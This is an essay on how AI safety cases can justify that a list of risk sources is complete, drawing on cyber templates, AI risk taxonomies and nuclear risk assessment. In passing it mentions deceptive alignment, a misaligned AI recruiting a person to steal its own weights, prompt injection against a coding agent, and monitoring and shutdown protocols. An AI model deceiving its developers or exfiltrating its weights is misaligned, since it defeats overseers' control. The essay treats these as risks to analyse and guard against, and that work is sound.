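# Risk modelling in AI safety cases: how to justify that a list of risk sources is complete

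## What a risk model does in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Offshore oil operators, railways and the armed forces adopted them later. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have taken them up more recently, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

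A common way to build a safety case is to list the things that could lead to a catastrophe and then show that the risk from each is acceptable. Risk modelling produces the list by tracing how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The argument holds only if the list leaves out nothing that would make the total risk unacceptable. This is the completeness claim, and it needs its own evidence.

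### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope fixes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

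Their worked sketch covers a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and if progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it does not cross a set of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results, reports from outside attackers, and a "risk identification report" with its method, taxonomy of risks and external verification.

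The safety case mentions that report in a single line, but much of the argument depends on it. The argument addresses only the red lines that someone thought to define, even though the objective covers any event that kills a thousand people, whatever the cause.

### A case that fails

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company wants to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its customers' machines. The scope of the safety case is one version of the agent, sold to businesses, for one year. The objective is to keep the chance that the agent causes more than $1 billion of damage in that year at or below 10 in 100,000.

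The company's analysts list three risk sources. Customers might use the agent to write malware, the agent might destroy data through a mistaken command, and attackers might plant instructions in files that the agent reads. The company tests for each, adds safeguards, and estimates the risks at 3, 1 and 2 in 100,000. The sum is 6 in 100,000, well under the limit, so the company concludes that the agent is safe enough to sell.

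Now suppose the list omits one risk. The agent sometimes tries to install a software package that does not exist. An attacker who notices which names it tends to make up can publish malicious packages under those names and wait for the agent to install them on thousands of machines. If the chance of a billion-dollar loss by this route is 30 in 100,000, the true total is about 36 in 100,000, more than three times the limit.

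The safety case failed at the step from "each of these sources is acceptable" to "the system is acceptable", because the company never wrote down the side-claim that would justify it. Every estimate the company made is still correct, no test gave a false result, and more testing for malware would not have helped.

### Terms

The standard vocabulary comes from two documents that define risk differently. The general risk management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,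 2026) gives the safety guide priority because protecting people is the main aim, and safety cases need the guide's definition too.

| Term | Meaning | In the coding agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | An element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | The agent's habit of making up package names |
| Hazard | A source of potential harm | A malicious package under one of those names |
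| Event | An occurrence, or a change in a set of circumstances | The agent installs the package |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment | The package wipes customers' systems |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | 30 in 100,000 a year for a loss above $1 billion |

"Risk source" is a wider term than "hazard". Hazards can do harm by their nature, and Ziosi and colleagues give high voltage and dangerous microbes as examples. Risk sources also include things that are not harmful in themselves, such as unclear authority over decisions, a badly specified objective and the made-up package name. The difference matters for completeness because an analyst who looks for dangerous things one at a time will probably miss the package name, which is harmless until it is combined with a public registry where anyone may claim it.

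The general vocabulary has no entry for "scenario", but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard or initiating event to a concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario names the hazard, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. In the coding agent's scenario, the agent makes up a package name, an attacker registers it, the agent installs the package, the customer's scanner misses it, the package spreads through a widely used product, and systems fail.

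Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" to mean scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building describes the path to harm, and risk estimation assigns it a likelihood and a severity. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of claiming a useful package name within the year, the package then has a 0.01 chance of reaching a widely used product unnoticed, and the damage after that has a 0.1 chance of exceeding $1 billion. Multiplying these gives the whole path a probability of 0.0003, or 30 in 100,000.

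The estimate needs the scenario because each factor is conditional on the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who learns from a hundred failed attempts and does better on the next. A risk model that treats the attempts as independent will understate the risk. They also object to the common practice of measuring only what an AI model can do. A capability is a source of risk, and a test score is an input to the risk model, but the score contains no information about who would attack, whom they would attack, or what the damage would be.

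### The order of work

Analysts set the scope before they list hazards. ISO/IEC have them identify the likely users first, then the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. Anything outside the scope never reaches the list. If the coding company had limited its scope to the agent's own output, it would have excluded the public registry before considering any hazards. Ziosi and colleagues consider the scope especially hard to set for frontier AI, because other firms adapt the models and connect them to their own tools. No standard method exists for listing these dependencies, and the researchers expect analysts to miss hazards where one component meets another.

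Next the analysts identify risk sources and enter them in a register. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a register that others can audit should also document the search's scope, assumptions and methods, and later changes to the list.

Analysts then turn to the scenarios, which usually outnumber those they have time to quantify. Touzet and colleagues recommend focusing on the scenarios likely to contribute most to the total risk. This is sensible, but it means that analysts set some scenarios aside on a rough judgement of their contribution, before making the estimates that would confirm it. The total can therefore leave out risk from a source that is on the list.

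The developer then estimates the risk and compares it with the limit. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and starts another round, because safeguards change the system. Treating a risk can create new ones, according to the ISO vocabulary in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. For instance, a tool that checks packages by installing them would give the attacker a new route. The list in the safety case therefore has to describe the system with its safeguards in place.

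The scenarios and estimates from a risk model serve as evidence in the safety case. Touzet and colleagues say that a case may rest on the claim that the developer has identified, estimated and mitigated all key hazards, and that the risk model supports the parts about identifying and estimating. This claim is difficult to justify because it covers all key hazards.

### What "complete" can mean

Nobody can verify that a list is complete in the sense of naming every risk source, because there is no master list to check it against. That standard is also too easy to meet on paper. The coding company could have written the single entry "the agent's code causes damage", which covers the made-up packages and everything else, but its estimate for that entry would still have left the packages out.

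A more modest standard is that the list names every source above a certain size. This sounds practical, but it does not protect the total. Write *T* for the tolerable risk, *L* for the risk from listed sources and *U* for the residual risk from unlisted sources. The system is safe enough if

*L* + *U* ≤ *T*.

With *T* at 10 and *L* at 6 in 100,000, the coding company has room for 4 in 100,000 from sources it did not list. Even if it has found every source above 1 in 100,000, five unlisted sources at 0.9 each would add 4.5 and put the system over the limit. A cut-off on size works only together with a cap on the number of small sources and on what they can do in combination.

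The safety case needs to show that the risks missing from the list add up to no more than *T* − *L*. This is a weaker claim than that the list names every source, because it allows for sources nobody has thought of. The claim is about their sum, so evidence can count for or against it without identifying each source. For example, a coding agent on a sealed machine with no network connection cannot fetch a malicious package, even if no analyst thought of that risk. The safety case then needs a separate argument that the seal holds. The closer *L* is to *T*, the less risk the list can leave out. If a company's listed risks already come to 9.9 out of 10, the omitted ones can add at most 0.1.

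Official language is inconsistent on this point. ISO/IEC explain "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and in that sense the coding agent was safe on the day of its release. But the same guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, without exempting hazards that nobody recognised. The general vocabulary is also stricter, with a note that the risk remaining after treatment can contain unidentified risk. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify known and foreseeable risks, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which collects the AI-specific sources named in the Act, presents them as a minimum for providers to extend. A provider could do all of this diligently and still exceed its limit because of something no one could have foreseen.

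### Whether a safety case can replace the risk model

Touzet and colleagues think many people in AI safety treat writing a safety case and building scenarios as the same activity. They believe that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, and that the risk model should be an input to the safety case.

Their main reason is that the writer of a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that would make the safety claim credible, whereas someone building scenarios tries to think of every way harm could arise. Safety cases also often replace a claim that nobody can test with a related one that somebody can. For example, "the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack" might become "the model fails these hacking exercises". This substitution may be reasonable within an argument, but nobody can reconstruct the path to harm from it afterwards. Touzet and colleagues also cite safety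 engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive case can hide failures nobody examined.

They do accept that safety cases reveal some failures through defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. How much this helps depends on what the case claims. "Your malware tests were too easy" is a defeater for the coding company's claim about malware. "You forgot the packages" is a defeater only if the company wrote that its three sources were the only ones that mattered. If it did, reviewers should look for this kind of objection.

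Buhl and colleagues, who defend safety cases, argue that making an implicit argument explicit exposes bad reasoning and gaps in the assurance, and shows how the overall judgement should change when a piece of evidence does. A safety case can combine very different kinds of evidence, and it lets developers choose the methods that suit their system, which is useful while no one knows which methods will last. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do, and list as a drawback that a safety case presupposes a fairly high standard of risk management. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, takes a similar position in *Safety cases at AISI*, which describes safety cases as an important part of a developer's approach but not the only one.

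None of these defenders proposes dropping risk analysis, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Touzet and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that safety cases do not aim to estimate likelihood and severity. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a numerical limit on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event, and a developer could hardly show that a system meets it without an estimate. Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber risk likewise breaks its claim down by attacker, target and type of harm. But the format of a safety case does not require its writer to search widely for risks first, and some people who favour safety cases share this criticism.

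Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, hold that risk management "informs and underpins" a safety case, and they find that existing work on frontier AI gives it too little attention. In their view, it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify, and a safety case without that groundwork risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Their illustrative example starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and supports it by examining two hazardous events: the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A real safety case with this structure would also need a reason to believe that no other event could cause a catastrophe.

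A risk model provides that reason in a safety case only if the model is itself complete enough. Ziosi and colleagues list how to make frontier AI risk models "sufficiently comprehensive" as an open problem on which researchers have no consensus.

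## Arguments from logical structure

Analysts can argue that a list of risk sources is complete by deriving it through repeated division. They start with everything that could go wrong, divide it into parts that together cover the whole, and keep dividing until each part is small enough to assess. If no division leaves anything out, neither does the final list. Completeness then seems to depend on logic rather than on how thoroughly the analysts searched.

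The safest division uses a property and its negation. Every cyberattack either uses a known technique or it does not. If *H* is the event that an AI system contributes to unacceptable harm through a cyberattack, and *A* means that the attack used a known technique, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* and *A*) + P(*H* and not *A*).

The equation holds for any property, including useless ones. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The two categories cover every case, but they don't help the analyst. A division helps only if it makes at least one part easier to assess, and the developer still has to show that the risk in every part is small.

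### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could build a cyber safety case from such divisions. The template uses an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm, even without safeguards. The paper presents the template as a proof of concept and does not apply it to a real system.

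Whenever the template breaks a claim into narrower ones, it needs a side-claim, marked with an "x", that the narrower claims together cover the original. Whether the list of cyber scenarios is complete depends on three of these side-claims, C1.X, C2.x and C3.x.

C1.X concerns the system as a whole. The template divides the total risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. C1.X combines the claim that the developer has identified every major domain with the claim that the individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. The second claim is easy to overlook, but without it a developer could allow each of eight domains the full amount of risk meant for the whole system, and the total could reach almost eight times the limit.

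Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support C1.X mostly with assessments by third parties, including governments. Developers could also cite hazard analyses such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The template treats the claim as out of scope, which leaves a gap between the two halves. The first half covers only "major" domains, and the second adds up only the domains on the list, so both could miss a large number of minor domains.

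One level down, the template divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. C2.x is the claim that these two categories cover every cyberattack that could make the risk unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues consider this logically true because the categories are opposites, and they offer no evidence for it.

The template breaks the conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method of attack and a target. One example is an AI system that helps a technically minded amateur find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. C3.x is the claim that the developer has chosen the right risk models. The supporting evidence (E3.1) is risk modelling by authoritative third parties, or outside validation of the developer's own work. The defeater (D3.1) is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret for national security reasons, so the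 people building the risk models may not know about them. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

The three-part form of the risk models allows a partial check. The list of targets is complete by definition, because the template defines a "soft target" as any asset that is not critical national infrastructure. The list of methods has no such catch-all. It consists of vulnerability discovery and exploitation, spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to their victims) and malware, followed by "etc." The template's seven levels of attacker, three methods and three classes of target give 63 combinations. Each method missing from the list would add 21 more, which an analyst who examined all 63 would still miss.

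The template also covers only human attackers. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out AI systems that act on their own, which they regarded as speculative in 2024. Because the template measures whether a system raises an attacker's skill, it also misses attackers who gain no skill but can attack more often or on a larger scale.

Claims in the template are either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign them probabilities, which would show how quickly doubts accumulate. For example, if a developer is 95% confident in each of the three side-claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 86% confident (0.95³) that all three hold. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete as "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

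### The branch for everything else

C2.x is less secure than it looks, because the template's appendix does not define conventional and novel attacks as opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed. A novel attack is a potential future attack that uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are still unknown. If researchers have described in detail how to plant malicious packages under names that coding agents make up, but no criminal has tried it yet, the attack is neither conventional, because nobody has observed it, nor novel, because its method is known. The safety case never addresses such an attack.

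A simple repair is to define "novel" as every cyberattack that is not conventional, which makes C2.x true by definition. But the novel branch then contains every attack that nobody has thought of, along with those that people have thought of but never seen. The developer still has to support C2.2, the claim that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, so the whole difficulty of completeness now lies in that claim.

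Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to foresee novel attacks or test for them. They therefore support C2.2 with three arrangements for the period after release:

- The developer monitors the system, its downstream uses and the wider threat landscape (E2.1).
- A written protocol commits the developer to revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk (E2.2).
- An emergency protocol sets out how to take the system offline quickly (E2.3).

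This evidence supports the claim that the developer can detect an attack, decide what to do and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. It does not show that novel attacks are rare or mild. If detection takes ten days, the decision two and the shutdown one, the argument covers only attacks that need more than thirteen days to do unacceptable damage.

Both defeaters for C2.2 are about this delay. Harm may occur before monitoring can detect it and the developer can respond, especially with an open-source model whose copies the developer does not control (D2.1). Developers also have strong incentives to avoid the most drastic responses, such as withdrawing a product from the market (D2.2). Goemans and colleagues leave the answers to a full safety case. They say that developers of open-source systems may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling, since nobody can effectively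 take such a system offline.

Monitoring works best if new dangers start small. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a related assumption explicit, that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human economic activity, they think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They believe progress is more gradual than this but could still be fast in calendar time, so developers have to respond quickly too.

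A split by negation is more useful when the developer can limit the remaining branch without knowing what is in it. For example, if a coding agent runs on a sealed machine, engineers can examine the seal. A split between "conventional" and "novel" attacks is based on what people know about attacks, and no comparable barrier keeps unknown attacks out.

### Testing only the easiest scenario

Goemans and colleagues have another way to reduce the need for a complete list. Developers should look for risk models comprehensively, but they need to evaluate only the "easiest" ones, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning runs as follows:

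1. Some harmful scenarios demand less of an AI system than others.
2. A system that can enable a harder scenario can also enable an easier one.
3. Tests show that this system cannot enable the easiest scenario.
4. The system therefore cannot enable any of the others.

If this argument works, it covers scenarios missing from the list as well as those on it. Its proponents do not claim certainty. Goemans and colleagues write that if a system fails at the basic scenarios, another area of high concern is "unlikely". The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of the same work, states that such a system is "very likely" to be incapable of harder actions.

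Step 2 is the weak point because it assumes that a single scale of difficulty applies to every scenario. In a made-up example, an attack through a software flaw needs a coding ability of 4 and no skill at persuasion, while tricking an employee into giving up a password needs a coding ability of 1 and a persuasion ability of 6. A system with a coding ability of 3 and a persuasion ability of 7 fails at the first attack but can enable the second. Neither attack is easier in the sense the argument needs, so the developer would have to test both.

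In general, the developer has to test every scenario for which no easier one exists. There is only one such scenario if ability is measured on a single scale, but there can be many if several abilities matter. The claim that the developer has found them all is another completeness claim. It may be easier to support than the original, since it covers fewer scenarios, but the argument no longer avoids the need to show that a list is complete.

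Analysts may also judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. Searching ten million lines of code for one error would exhaust a human expert, but a computer can do it without tiring. Analysts may therefore think that a scenario involving such work requires an advanced system, when a system that fails at something they consider basic could carry it out.

The attacker's skill complicates the ranking further. An amateur needs help with every stage of an attack, but an expert may lack only one piece. A system that cannot guide an amateur through an attack on a power company might still give an expert the missing piece. The expert's scenario then demands less of the AI system, even though the attack as a whole is more sophisticated. A developer that tested the system only with amateurs would miss this scenario.

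Some risks do not require the system to be capable. The coding agent's made-up package names are errors, and a less capable agent might make more of them. Evidence that the agent is a poor hacker would not lower the risk estimate for that scenario. The easiest-scenario argument therefore applies only to harms that require ability, and the developer has to address accidents separately.

A developer could check step 2 by testing many models on tasks that draw on different abilities. If models that succeed at harder tasks almost always succeed at easier ones, a single scale is a reasonable approximation for those tasks. If models often fail at an easy task and pass a hard one, the developer should not extend a result from the easiest scenario to the rest. Neither result would show whether a single scale fits abilities that the tasks did not measure.

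Even where the scale holds, the argument works best for weak systems. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because it is then less certain that the tests measure the real capability and that the threshold is in the right place. Once a system can enable the easiest scenario, the argument does not show which harder ones it can enable.

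### Exhaustive categories and missing scenarios

Critch and Russell set out to produce an exhaustive taxonomy of societal-scale harm from AI. They borrow the logic of fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. If the branches at every fork cover all possibilities, the endpoints do too. Their tree sorts each harm with five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

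| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
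| Were they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

Answering yes to all five questions leads to Type 6, state weaponization. The first question provides much of the list's completeness, because Types 2 to 6 all assume an identifiable creator with intentions and Type 1 covers every case without one. Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market.

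The tree does prompt analysts to consider risks they might have ignored. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy was not exhaustive, because it assumed that an AI system's creators share a single intention. Their own Type 1 led them to a story in which automated companies trade increasingly with one another until nobody can stop them, although no single developer is to blame.

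But a classification can have a category for every harm without describing each one. Suppose the made-up package names caused damage on a societal scale, and the coding company had expected its agent to have a major impact without posing a substantial risk. The harm would belong to Type 3, "worse than expected", but that label would not lead an analyst to check a public package registry. Type 3 is especially unhelpful for finding harms because it contains only those that the creators did not expect. If the company had foreseen a substantial risk and released the agent anyway, the same harm would belong to Type 4.

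Google DeepMind's risk areas serve a different purpose. Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar mitigations:

- In misuse, a user instructs the AI system to cause harm.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.
- In mistakes, a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would.
- In structural risks, harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

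Shah and colleagues state that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". The package attack shows how a case can fall outside them. It is not misuse, because the attacker never uses the agent. It is not misalignment, because the agent does not know that the package is malicious. It does not quite fit the definition of a mistake, because the agent's output does not cause the harm directly; the attacker has to register the package first. It is not a structural risk either, because a better safeguard on that one agent would have prevented it. Someone could stretch one of the definitions to cover the case, but a developer should not cite the four areas as proof that its list is complete. The approach itself addresses only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out the other two areas, partly because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely.

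Nuclear engineers have a firmer basis for their categories. In a master logic diagram, they start from an outcome such as a release of radioactive material and work down through the conditions that could cause it. Reactor fuel overheats only if it produces more heat than the cooling removes, so either the heat production is too high or the cooling is too low. The next levels cover the ways cooling can fail. The bottom level lists initiating events, the disturbances that start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of electrical power.

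Physics guarantees that the upper levels of the diagram are complete, but to list everything that could break a pipe or block a pump, engineers need to know the plant, its surroundings and how people operate it. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which is official guidance for US nuclear plants, says that a model of every possible initiating event would be unmanageable, so analysts group events and give each group characteristics at least as severe as those of any event in it. An unlisted event does not invalidate the estimate if it belongs to a group whose assumptions already cover its severity and frequency.

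For AI, too, exhaustive categories would lead to a complete risk estimate only if the developer had an upper limit on the risk from each category, including the risk from scenarios nobody has described. Neither Critch and Russell's tree nor Google DeepMind's four areas include such limits.

### The risk left over for unlisted sources

As an illustration, suppose the tolerable risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the safety case lists eight sources at 1 in 100,000 each. With *T* at 10 and *L* at 8 in 100,000, the residual risk from unlisted sources must satisfy

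*U* ≤ *T* − *L* = 10 − 8 = 2.

The sources missing from the list can therefore contribute at most 2 in 100,000 a year together. If each is as large as the listed ones, there can be at most two, so the analysts must have found at least eight out of ten. If each is a tenth of that size, there can be up to twenty.

Errors in the estimates use up the same allowance as omitted sources. If the true risk from each of the eight listed sources is 1.25 in 100,000, together they come to 10 in 100,000 and leave nothing for omissions. A developer cannot justify the remaining allowance of 2 in 100,000 by pointing to a thorough search if it also needs that allowance to cover errors in its estimates for the listed sources.

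Goemans and colleagues' template does not permit this subtraction because its threshold is qualitative. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and that attaching test results to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. The objection is fair, but without a number a reviewer cannot compare the risk from possible omissions with the risk still allowed.

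Nuclear operators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to model how accidents develop and estimate how often they would damage the reactor core. In US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on the uncertainties in these assessments, Drouin and colleagues use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about risk contributors that the model does not account for. In August 2026, the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* page still listed their 2017 revision as the latest.

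They separate known omissions from unknown ones. With a known omission, a plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have left out fires caused by earthquakes because they believed the contribution was negligible. The operator can extend the model, narrow the proposed change to the plant so that the omission is irrelevant to it, or show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision.

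Drouin and colleagues call the third option screening. Some screening needs no numbers. For example, analysts can rule out avalanches for a plant in the middle of a desert. In other cases, analysts calculate a bound. They assume the worst credible outcome and a frequency at least as high as the true one, and check whether the result is still small. For a fire, they could assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. They then do not have to model how each fire spreads, because the assumption covers every fire in the room.

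A bound fails if it does not cover the full range of possibilities. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a coolant leak analysis that considers only pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches. This analysis is not bounding, because a smaller or larger break could have a worse outcome.

Drouin and colleagues also limit the combined contribution of small omissions. In one of their examples, each accident sequence that analysts leave out should contribute less than 1% of the estimated frequency of core damage from the hazard being analysed, and all the omitted sequences together should contribute less than 5%. The cumulative limit takes precedence, because otherwise analysts could divide a significant accident into dozens of small variants and dismiss each one.

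In the illustration, a 5% limit would let known omissions add about 0.4 in 100,000 to the 8 from the listed sources. That would leave about 1.6 for sources that nobody has identified. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding works only for omissions that analysts know exist, and that decision-makers have to deal with unknown ones by other means, such as safety margins.

When the modelled risk is close to the limit, the NRC's staff require a more convincing argument from the operator that the missing items are insignificant. Applications get the lightest review when their results are "well below" the limit, which means lower by roughly a factor of ten or more. If the listed risk in the illustration were 1 in 100,000 instead of 8 in 100,000, unlisted sources could add up to nine times the listed risk before the total exceeded the limit.

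The size of a margin still needs justification. A factor of ten is enough only if there is reason to believe that the analysts have identified at least a tenth of the risk, and the structure of the list cannot establish this.

### Interactions and adversaries

The subtraction assumes that the risks on the list can be added. Drouin and colleagues justify adding the results for different hazards and plant operating states on the grounds that they are independent. The sum of several probabilities is never lower than the chance that at least one of the events happens, even if the events are not independent. But the total can still be too low unless each estimate includes the ways in which the other sources could make that event more likely, and harms that need two sources at once have their own entries.

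Shah and colleagues describe such a harm, in which a misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An analyst who assessed human misuse and misalignment separately could judge both acceptable and never consider the person and the AI system working together. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the mitigations for each area will usually be productive, but they say future work should consider mitigations specific to combinations.

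The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sources. The eight sources in the illustration form 28 pairs. If each pair creates an additional risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the pairs together contribute 2.8 in 100,000, which is more than the 2 in 100,000 available for everything unlisted. Most pairs in a real system may be harmless, but the developer has to give a reason for thinking so.

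Nuclear guidance partly protects against hidden connections between failures. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts who screen equipment failures to consider that an earthquake can damage similar components at the same time. They also limit how far analysts can lower a risk estimate by multiplying the probabilities of human errors. Three errors with a probability of 1 in 100 each would have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000,000 if they were independent. They suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 unless a detailed analysis justifies a lower figure, because the errors may share a cause that the model leaves out, such as an operator's medical emergency. An AI developer could set a similar minimum for the probability that several safeguards fail together, though it would need its own evidence for the number.

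An attacker who finds the listed routes blocked can also look for one that is not on the list, so safeguards against listed risks can increase the unlisted risk. This problem does not arise with earthquakes, because leaving one out of a model does not make it more likely.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, 90 by listed routes and 10 by unlisted ones, and the unlisted attempts create a risk of 1 in 100,000. The developer then blocks the listed routes, and half of the attackers who had used them switch to unlisted ones, raising the number of unlisted attempts to 55. If each is as likely to succeed as before, the unlisted risk rises to 5.5 in 100,000. The listed risk has fallen, possibly by much more, so the safeguards may well be worth having. But the developer cannot reuse its old estimate of the unlisted risk in the new safety case.

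Attackers may also put much more effort into misusing a system than the developer's own testers did. Shah and colleagues therefore consider it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot misuse a system merely because those testers failed to. To compensate, they propose giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. They also recommend separating the testers from the team that built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

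Advantages of this kind make a test more demanding on the routes that the testers try, but they help less with routes that require something only the attacker has. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may hold private data on software vulnerabilities that evaluators cannot obtain, and could use it to train a model to perform better than it did in the developer's tests. They recommend setting capability thresholds conservatively, so that some improvement after release would not make the system dangerous. This allows for an attacker who does better than expected at a task the developer measured, but it gives no protection against an attack that depends on a capability the developer never tested.

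## Hazard analysis procedures and the coverage they give

After dividing risks into categories, analysts still have to identify the specific risks in each one. Engineers in older industries do this with hazard analysis procedures, which turn a description of a system into a fixed set of questions. Analysts answer each question and record every answer that could lead to harm.

A hazard analysis procedure takes its questions from a description of the system, which may be a list of parts, a flow diagram or a chart of who gives orders to whom. A reviewer can check whether the analysts asked all the questions, which nobody can do after a brainstorming session. But the procedure can be complete only with respect to that description.

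### How the procedures generate their lists

A team uses a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, to look for departures from the intended design. The team divides a plant into sections and lists the important parameters in each, such as flow, pressure and temperature. It then combines each parameter with standard guidewords, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "reverse flow" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist. Five parameters and seven guidewords give 35 combinations per section, though the team skips any that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature".

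The guidewords also apply to data. If a coding agent reads files from a repository, "more" prompts the team to consider whether it could read files it does not need, and "other than" prompts them to consider whether it could read a file someone has altered. The resulting list covers deviations in the parameters the team chose. HAZOP is weaker when the intended design is itself dangerous. If the company meant the agent to have write access to every repository, that access is not a deviation, so the team will not find it by applying the guidewords.

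Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. Analysts write down the ways each component could fail, then the effect of each failure on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. Many teams also score the failures for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first. FMEA covers single failures that the analysts thought of, in the components they listed. Engineers have long known that a valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, but nobody has a comparably short and settled list of failure modes for a language model.

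Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that analysts choose an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and use AND and OR gates to show which combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events would produce it. The smallest combinations that suffice are called minimal cut sets. Event trees work forwards from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply both methods on a large scale.

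Suppose a harmful change to a company's software reaches customers if a coding agent writes it (*W*), the automatic tests miss it (*M*), and the human reviewer either overlooks it (*R*) or skips the review (*S*). The tree is

*H* = *W* and *M* and (*R* or *S*),

and its minimal cut sets are {*W*, *M*, *R*} and {*W*, *M*, *S*}. If the probabilities for a given month are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, and the events are independent, the probability of the harm is

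0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0022.

Suppose the company also has an emergency release route that bypasses both tests and review, and that a harmful change has a 0.05 chance of taking it. The true probability is then about 0.0071, more than three times the estimate. The analysts' logic and arithmetic were correct, and they could not have found the missing branch by examining the tree. A fault tree also covers only the causes of its own top event, so analysts need another way to decide which harms need a tree.

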